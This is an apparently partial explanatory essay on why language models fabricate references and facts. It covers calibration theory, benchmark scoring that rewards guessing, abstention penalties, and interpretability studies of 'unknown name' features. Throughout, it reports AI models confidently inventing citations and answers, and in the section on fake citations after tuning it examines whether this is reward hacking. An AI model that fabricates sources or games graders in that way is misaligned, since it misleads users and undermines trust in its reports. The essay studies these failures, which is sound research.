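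Six widely used small models gave a meaning for a made-up term 33.4% of the time when the prompt asked for one, and still failed to reject the term 16.2% of the time when the prompt asked whether it existed. So a prompt that assumed the term was real roughly doubled the rate. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because a few of the made-up terms can be interpreted. Jung and Gonen count "levamisole dermatitis" as nonexistent, for example, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is a skin inflammation, so a doctor could make a fair guess at the meaning.

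The models also differed greatly on the same prompts. Gemma 3 gave information about nonexistent things in 73.3% of its responses, and Llama 3.1 in 7.3%. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, a 2026 study of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found a similar gap. That model invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, while three comparable models did so about 7% to 26% of the time.

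The same is true of more capable systems. None of the main prompts in Yang and Wang's test warned that a problem might be impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two of the 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30. On BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions written in real technical vocabulary, Arena reports that the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 91% figure needs some caution because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three models that graded the answers.

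A model can therefore learn to object without being told it may. Before the autumn of 2025, most models accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Training can also have the opposite effect. In *AbstentionBench*, a test of 20 models on questions they should decline to answer, additional reasoning training made models decline 24% less often on average. Careful instructions in the prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

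All of these questions contain something false or impossible, but many fabrications came in response to requests that didn't. The essay *epistemic ducks* describes Riff, an application built on GPT-3 that imitates a professor's office hours. The writer asked Riff for books on a subject she knew well. It recommended "Digital Anthropology" by Hockings, a real British anthropologist who had never worked in that field or written such a book. Riff did this even though it was fetching information from the web and Wikipedia to make its answers more reliable.

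A quiz question about the president in 1600 has no true answer of the kind the quiz requires, so a model that keeps to the format has to make one up. A request for books on anthropology has many true answers, any of which would have fit the format as well as the false one. GPT-3 could also have cited real research in Sharples's essay, because the Dunns did publish on learning styles. The prompt can explain why GPT-3 wrote a reference there, but not why the reference was false.

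## Why rare facts get guessed

Each detail in a reference can be likely in its place even if nobody ever published the whole. This explains why false references look right, but not why a model gives them so much probability. The machine learning theorists Adam Tauman Kalai and Santosh Vempala have partly answered that second question. They proved that, for a certain kind of rare fact, a model that predicts text well should produce false statements at a predictable minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

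### One field at a time

When Sharples asked for a reference list, the essay already cited "Dunn and Dunn (1997)". The initials R. and K. are very likely after those surnames, because the Dunns' real publications carry them. The Dunns worked on learning styles, so a title that begins with "Learning styles" is likely too, and "Research and practice" is an ordinary academic subtitle. An education journal fits that title, and many volume, issue and page numbers would look normal after it. GPT-3 could write every field without having trained on any paper that combined them.

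The probability of the whole reference is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(reference) = P(authors) × P(year | authors) × P(title | authors, year) × P(journal | authors, year, title) × P(pages | all of these)

Suppose a user wants one particular paper, and each of the five fields has a 0.6 probability of matching it, independently of the other four. All five then match with a probability of 0.6⁵ = 0.078, or about 8%. Three or four match about 60% of the time, so most of these references would be largely right but contain an error. Walters and Wilder, who check only the authors and title, would count 0.6² = 36% of the references as real.

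In a real model the fields depend on each other. If a famous paper appears on thousands of web pages, its authors and year make its title easy to predict, and the title makes the journal easy to predict. Mistakes also affect later fields. Once a model has written a year in which the authors published nothing, no continuation can make the reference real. If the five fields always matched or failed together, the complete reference would match 60% of the time, the same rate as each field. Real models probably fall between that case and fully independent fields, as the real titles with invented co-authors in Topaz and colleagues' test suggest.

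Writing one token at a time does not by itself cause a model to invent references, although limits on computation might, and even though the model produces a year before the choice of paper is fixed. Kalai and Vempala (2023) explain why in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token, so a perfect predictor of reference lists would also write one token at a time, and its references would all be real.

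### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if a program uses the same probabilities to write new sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them will be false. Language models are trained to predict the next word, and people then use them to write new text.

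The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from rules or from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the example of the novel *The Shining*, which came out in 1977, a date no rule determined. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, so a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen it.

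The theorem also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group the statements that a language model produces with about the same probability, say one in a million. If the model is calibrated, these statements also appear in real documents one time in a million on average.

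Suppose the training text consists of a million documents, each with one arbitrary fact, and 200,000 of those facts appear exactly once. If you remove a document at random, there is a 20% chance that its fact appears in none of the others and could not be inferred from them. By the same reasoning, roughly 20% of new documents should contain a fact that the training text lacks. This method goes back to Alan Turing, and statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate.

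A calibrated model has to allow for those missing facts, so roughly 20% of what it writes will be statements it has never seen. The training text does not show which unseen statements are true, and there are far more false ones. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false. In symbols, Kalai and Vempala's simplest version is:

h ≥ s − m − 300 × F/W − 7/√n

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Contribution |
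|---|---|---|---|
| h | Share of the model's statements of this kind that are false | To be found | |
| s | Facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents | 200,000 in 1,000,000 | 0.200 |
| m | Miscalibration, from 0 (none) to 1 | 0.03 | −0.030 |
| F/W | Number of true facts divided by number of plausible falsehoods | 1 in 100,000 | −0.003 |
| n | Number of training documents | 1,000,000 | −0.007 |

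In this example, at least 16% of the model's statements of this kind are false. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99% over the possible worlds and training sets. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the model never saw. The model's errors are not necessarily about the facts that appear once, since it may have learned those perfectly well.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

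- The documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- Each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and all of those facts are true.
- Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and equally likely to turn up in new text.
- The model writes without a prompt.

Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is, so dropping them should lead to more false statements. The fourth is different, because real facts often follow patterns. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax this assumption, but one has an error term that grows with the amount of training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that with enough text, such a bound becomes vacuous.

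Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations, where they could control how often each fact appeared. The rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from near zero as the share of facts that appeared only once increased. They then deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the rate of false statements, as the formula allows.

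### Are references rare facts?

The theorem fits some of GPT-3's inventions much better than others. The name of Warren Harding's great-grandfather may appear on only one genealogy page in GPT-3's training data, or nowhere in it. But Kalai and Vempala doubt that their theorem applies to academic papers. Researchers publish to be noticed, so a paper tends to appear on its author's website, in an index and in other papers' reference lists. If almost every paper appears several times, s is close to zero and the theorem does not require the model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest instead that the model may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else.

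Some papers are probably still rare in the training text. GPT-3's training skipped much of its web crawl, and new papers have had little time to collect mentions. This fits the high error rate that Xu and colleagues found for recent references. Rarity explains the Dunns' case less well, because other researchers had cited their real publications for years.

### Writing statements and judging them

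Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other kinds of error. The team, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three systems for the title of his doctoral dissertation, without web search:

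| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The actual dissertation | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

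All three titles fit Kalai's field. ChatGPT also named the right university and was only one year off, so a reader who checked those details first might well have trusted its title.

To explain such errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training distribution and half of random errors. Any language model can take this test. If it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, that counts as the verdict "valid", and otherwise as "error". The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that:

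error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, and E is the number of possible errors. δ measures miscalibration at the threshold by comparing how often the model's text and real text fall above it.

Suppose, for example, that a model has learned nothing about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model rejects them all. It correctly rejects the random errors but also rejects the true statements, so it gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. With V/E = 1/364, the formula gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. When the same model writes a birthday, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

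The comparison is useful because researchers already understand why programs misjudge things. Sometimes there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays. Sometimes there is a pattern, but the model is badly suited to it. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", though there is only one. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly.

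The 2025 paper also improves the seen-once bound by including prompts and allowing "I don't know" as a valid answer. The earlier version is no use for birthdays. With 364 wrong dates for every right one, the term 300 × F/W is 0.82, which would cancel out almost any value of s. The new version replaces it with 2/364:

h ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. If N is 100 million, a fifth of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, and δ is 0.03, the minimum error rate is about 15%. The capitals of countries appear many times, so s is zero and the formula gives no minimum, which is consistent with how rarely models get them wrong.

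### Tests that reward guessing

These results apply to base models, but companies train their models further before release, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this aim. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", a model scores best by always guessing. Even a randomly guessed birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

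"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) reviews ten widely used tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a grader scores each response from 1 to 10. The grading instructions give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so a confident false answer could score higher than an honest refusal.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version that appeared in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

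| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models always to answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini apparently scored lower in the first comparison because it declined to answer so often.

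### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The test's designer picks a threshold t, the confidence above which a model should answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

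p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2; the *Nature* version corrects it. The reference with an 8% chance of being right in all five fields would earn an average of 0.08 points on an ordinary test. With a penalty of 1, it would lose an average of 0.84 points, so the model should decline to give a reference. Applying the same penalty afterwards to the SimpleQA answers above would give o4-mini −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. GPT-5-mini would score much higher than o4-mini, but slightly below the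 0 points it would have earned by declining every question.

Deducting points for wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. The proposal is new in telling the model the rule and in adding it to the tests that developers already compete on. Kalai and colleagues doubt that another specialised test for false statements would help much while most well-known tests still reward guessing.

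### Do models follow the rule?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined to answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
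| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's score under the penalty. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected it. Kalai and colleagues also report that the method helped when the prompt stated a penalty of zero, but for that condition they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

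The four models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose. But without the check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

A rise in refusals doesn't prove that a model is applying the threshold, either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that figure to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased refusals further, but they fell by 0.8 percentage points. Refusals had little room to rise above 91%, but a higher threshold didn't increase them without the extra line either, so the change in refusals came from the wording rather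 than the threshold.

Moon also used a separate program, rather than the model, to decide which answers to give. The program estimated the probability that each answer was right, using the model's own assessment and a set of questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if the estimate was below a threshold. It let through 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It was less reliable when the known answers came from a different set of questions.

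Training a model to follow the rule is difficult too. Moon trained one on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.3. The lower threshold should have made it answer more questions, but it answered 17%, compared with 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon added a request to reply in a few words. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which uses the same penalty as a training reward, describes two earlier explanations for such failures, that random thresholds make the training signal too noisy and that a single model lacks the capacity to learn every threshold at once.

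### Objections and replies

The theorem in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" concerns a model whose only goal is to predict text. It does not show that false statements are unavoidable, because a model can always decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to everything else and never makes an error. This program predicts ordinary text very badly, so it is not calibrated and the theorem does not apply to it.

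Developers don't release many models like that any more, and tuning often damages calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but much less closely afterwards. If m in the earlier example were 0.25 instead of 0.03, the minimum would fall below zero and the theorem would be uninformative. The theorem therefore explains the original GPT-3 better than it explains ChatGPT.

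Poor calibration does not make a model truthful, however. Miao and Kearns reduced false statements by disturbing calibration in a particular way, but *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that losing calibration increased false statements under a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one record. The formula sets only a minimum rate of false statements, and a badly calibrated model can be far above it.

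For tuned models, the explanation has to rest mainly on the argument about tests, which is harder to prove. OpenAI concedes in its summary for general readers, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause false statements. This argument can't explain why the GPT-3 of 2020 guessed, because nobody had tuned that model to do well on tests.

The argument is weaker for references when a program can search, because it can look up whether a paper exists, while a birthday may not be on the web at all. Kalai and Vempala see good reason to use a database, even one built only from the training text, because it stores titles more reliably than a neural network. Kalai and colleagues reply that search sometimes finds nothing, and that an ordinary test still rewards a guess when this happens. That is true of any system, but a product that printed only references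 it could find would not need to estimate its own confidence.

The last objection is that many errors don't involve arbitrary facts. GPT-3 makes mistakes in arithmetic, where the answers follow rules, and its answer about knuckles and arthritis repeats something people believe. Kalai and colleagues accept this and list poor models and false training text as separate causes. Their comparison with judging covers all of these errors, but it is less informative when applied more generally. For birthdays, it gives a number that depends on how often facts appear. For references, it shows only that a model which can't tell real ones from false ones will write false ones, and doesn't explain why the model can't tell them apart.

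### Invented references after tuning

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, directly tested whether tuning encourages models to invent references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. A model could do this by inventing references if graders count sources without checking them. Naboulsi asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no correct source.

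Tuned models invented references in 39.5% of their answers to a neutral prompt and in 68.9% when the prompt asked for citations. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, the rate was 47.1%, so length explains only part of the increase. For three base models, the rate fell from 15.8% to 2.5% when the prompt asked for citations. But base models rarely cite anything, so they have few chances to invent a source. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, behaved like the tuned models.

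Tuning did not increase invention most for rarely cited sources, where a false reference is especially tempting, although Naboulsi had predicted it would. Much of the increase had also appeared after the first stage of tuning, before anyone had scored the model's own answers. That suggests a simpler explanation, which Naboulsi also considers: tuned models follow instructions, so they supply references when asked, whether or not they can produce real ones. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

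## Whether a model registers that it does not know

A model that invents a reference may still contain some sign that it has no real paper to cite. Whether it does affects which word fits, because "lie" implies something like knowledge of the truth, while "confabulation" implies that the knowledge is missing. Researchers can't observe a belief directly, so they look for a measurable difference between questions a model can answer and questions it can't, either in its replies to follow-up questions or in the numbers it computes while answering.

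### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. Nearly all were base models, so they are closer to the GPT-3 of 2020 than most models in later studies are.

In one test, a model answered a question and was then shown the question and its answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers recorded the probability it gave to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and uninformative. With 20 examples it became informative, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short questions, the model judged its answers even better when the prompt also listed five of its own attempts. If the question asked for the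 third president of the United States, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each.

Models of every size judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own. That makes sense, since a model tends to produce only answers to which it already gives a fair probability. The models also did badly when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question, and even the largest chose it too rarely.

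In a second test, the model had to predict from the question alone whether it could answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues generated 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. The scores below are AUROCs, which give the chance that the largest model's prediction ranks a question it can usually answer above one it usually can't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

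| Task | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model was good at predicting which trivia questions it would answer correctly, but it might have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with similar abilities but different training text, and each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's. The model learned to make these predictions from thousands of marked answers, so the test shows that the information could be extracted from the model. It doesn't show that the model used this information before that training.

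### Asking who wrote the paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried a similar approach on invented references. They asked six models for 1,000 titles each, five on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if an exact search on Bing found nothing. The share of invented titles fell from over 70% for GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, the version with reinforcement learning) to under 50% for GPT-4.

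The researchers then questioned each model in separate sessions about the titles it had generated. They asked ten times whether each paper existed and three times who had written it, and had the model score how much the lists of authors overlapped. They took the idea from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask for details. In their example, a model answered that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as its authors in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

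With GPT-4, both kinds of question worked well. The question about authors scored 0.878 on the same scale as above, and the best version of the yes-or-no question scored 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the question about authors worked better. But in an appendix, Agrawal and colleagues report that the checks were not effective for the two smaller Llama models or for text-davinci-003, the one version of GPT-3 they tested. Their conclusion that a model can be said to "know" when it is inventing a reference therefore doesn't extend to text-davinci-003.

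The method also fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The reference in Sharples's essay might well have passed too, because the Dunns are an obvious guess for a title that begins with "Learning styles".

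Agrawal and colleagues argue that if a model can identify its own inventions, the problem may lie in how it generates text rather than in what it learned. Their results for GPT-4 support this, but the evidence comes from several sessions, while a model writing a reference list works within a single session.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Repeated answers are harder to compare when they are sentences instead of names, because two sentences can differ in every word and still mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) published a solution in *Nature*, titled *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They compute entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is, over the meanings of the answers.

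The program asks a model the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups. Here are two made-up cases:

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
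| Who was Warren Harding's great-grandfather? | "Amos Harding" (5), "Amos Nevins" (3), "George Harding" (2) | 1.03 | 1.03 |

If every wording counts as a different answer, the model looks slightly less certain about Paris than about Harding's family. Grouping the answers by meaning corrects this. All ten answers about France fall into one group, so p = 1 and the entropy is zero. The answers about Harding stay in three groups, with an entropy of 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03. A user could then set a limit, say 0.5, above which the program withholds the answer.

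Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, biomedical questions, real Google queries and other datasets. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording and 0.698 for the True/False test from Kadavath and colleagues.

One question was about the function of the protein STARD10, which transports lipids. In different attempts, Llama 2 described it as a regulator of cell growth, the cell's internal skeleton, genetic recombination and fat metabolism. No single answer showed any doubt, but the differences between them made the model's uncertainty obvious. The method can also raise false alarms. When the model dated the launch of a television service to "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others, the program treated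 the two dates as different meanings.

The method's main weakness is that it misses a false answer if the model gives it every time. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024). GPT-3's answer about knuckles and arthritis could be a mistake of this kind, since it repeats a popular belief.

Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a "confabulation" if it is wrong and changes for no good reason between attempts. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right one and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call that a semantic illusion, because some attempts are right. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, even though they use "confabulation" in incompatible ways.

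Repeated sampling has also worked on GPT-3. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, scored above 93% at detecting false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). This score isn't comparable with 0.790 because it uses a different measure, which rises when false sentences are common.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) also gives reason to expect this from base models in general. It reports tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated over meanings. When 70% of a model's answers to a question had the same meaning, that shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Tuning a model or having it reason step by step could destroy this match. The evidence covers only short answers, as *Semantic Calibration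 Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out, and a reference list is much longer.

### Doubt that does not reach the text

A spread of probabilities is of little use to a reader who sees only one answer. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained only to continue texts in Classical Chinese. Invented historical events scored 2.39 times as high as real ones on a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. But the model used cautious phrases more often for questions it could answer than for those it could not, because such phrases are a matter of style in classical texts.

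This is a small specialised model, and the higher probability it gives to events from its training text is what training should produce. The result still offers a plausible explanation for GPT-3's "Polly (or Mary)", since a model can copy a genealogist's cautious phrasing without that phrasing reflecting its own probabilities.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Each layer of a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and label each one by looking at the text that activates it.

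Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones.

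They found both kinds, mostly in the middle layers. One feature was active on the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same features worked for all four types of name, and they found similar features in Llama 3.1.

The dictionary came from the base model, so these features existed before anyone had trained Gemma to decline questions. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smaller tuned Gemma, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

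The team also asked the smaller model whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, and it leaned towards "yes" even for the unknown ones. Its internal numbers separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones much better than its answers did.

### How a familiar name can lead to an invention

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the next step, from recognising a name to answering or declining. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball. In a chat, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. They traced the difference as follows:

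1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group. The model declines.
3. Michael Jordan's name activates features about him, which in turn activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".
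4. A name can be familiar even though the model can't produce the fact in question. The "known answer" features may then suppress the refusal anyway, and the model produces a likely answer.

The researchers' example of the fourth step is an invented attribution. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

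Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the fourth step a "misfire". The researchers could also cause a misfire by activating the "known answer" features when asking the model about Batkin. The model then named a sport such as chess.

This account fits the Dunn and Dunn reference in one respect, since the authors' names were familiar and the paper did not exist. But the GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, with no default refusal for a familiar name to switch off, so the pickleball answer is the better comparison.

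Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their account. They had to change the features far beyond their usual values to get clear effects, and activating "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Does the model use the signal?

Strengthening a feature far beyond its normal range may change an answer in ways that never occur naturally. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the smaller Gemma 2 model, using the features Ferrando and colleagues had found. The strong intervention again raised the share of declined questions, from 33% to 79%. But when Che and Li set the "unknown" feature to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

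They also compared questions that used a common name, such as the video game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, with questions that used a rare abbreviation, such as BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state at that point from the common-name question to the abbreviation question recovered nearly all of the gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it.

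So the model contains information that affects its answers, but these two features carry little of it. Che and Li had more success with a broader measure, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1, copying this measure from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined. Removing it had almost no effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information.

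Some apparent signs of ignorance may also reflect a general tendency to decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that the internal pattern behind "I don't know" largely overlaps with the one behind refusals of harmful requests.

### Looking for a false reference inside a model

In the most direct test on references, Chen, Quan and colleagues (*Where Fake Citations Are Made*, 2026) had nine models generate 108,000 references on computer science topics and checked each field separately. When a prompt asked for 15 references, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time.

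The team then trained simple classifiers on the internal states of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, to separate true fields from false ones. The classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on. On any other field, such as the author for a classifier trained on titles, they scored between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. If the model has an internal signal that a reference is false, it seems to have separate signals for different fields rather than one for the whole reference.

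The classifiers read the model's internal states while it processed a finished reference, so a signal found this way might come too late to prevent the error. Chen and colleagues also intervened while the model was writing, by switching off 224 neurons (the model's smallest computing units) that they had linked to false titles. The share of correct titles rose from 76.3% to 82.8%. Making the same neurons four times as active reduced it to 4.7%, but this is weaker evidence because such a large change also ruined the other fields. The sample was also small, with only ten topics.

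Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting or reducing false answers on two models. The detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more readily than confident false ones, which readers most need help with. For errors that no rephrasing could correct, the models' internal signals were more informative than anything in the output.

### The GPT-3 of 2020

These findings make it plausible that GPT-3 had some signal of when it did not know something. The base models in Kadavath and colleagues' tests had one, and Gemma had features for unfamiliar names before tuning. When a prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, later versions of GPT-3 sometimes used it sensibly. But the consistency checks on references failed with text-davinci-003, which was trained more extensively than the original GPT-3.

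Nobody outside OpenAI could examine GPT-3's internal state. Outsiders could have tested the model by asking it the same question many times, but people usually saved only one answer. The commenter who asked about Harding's great-grandparents saved several, and those answers differ in the way that Farquhar and colleagues' method would detect. But they came from text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3.

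## Objections to the word "hallucination"

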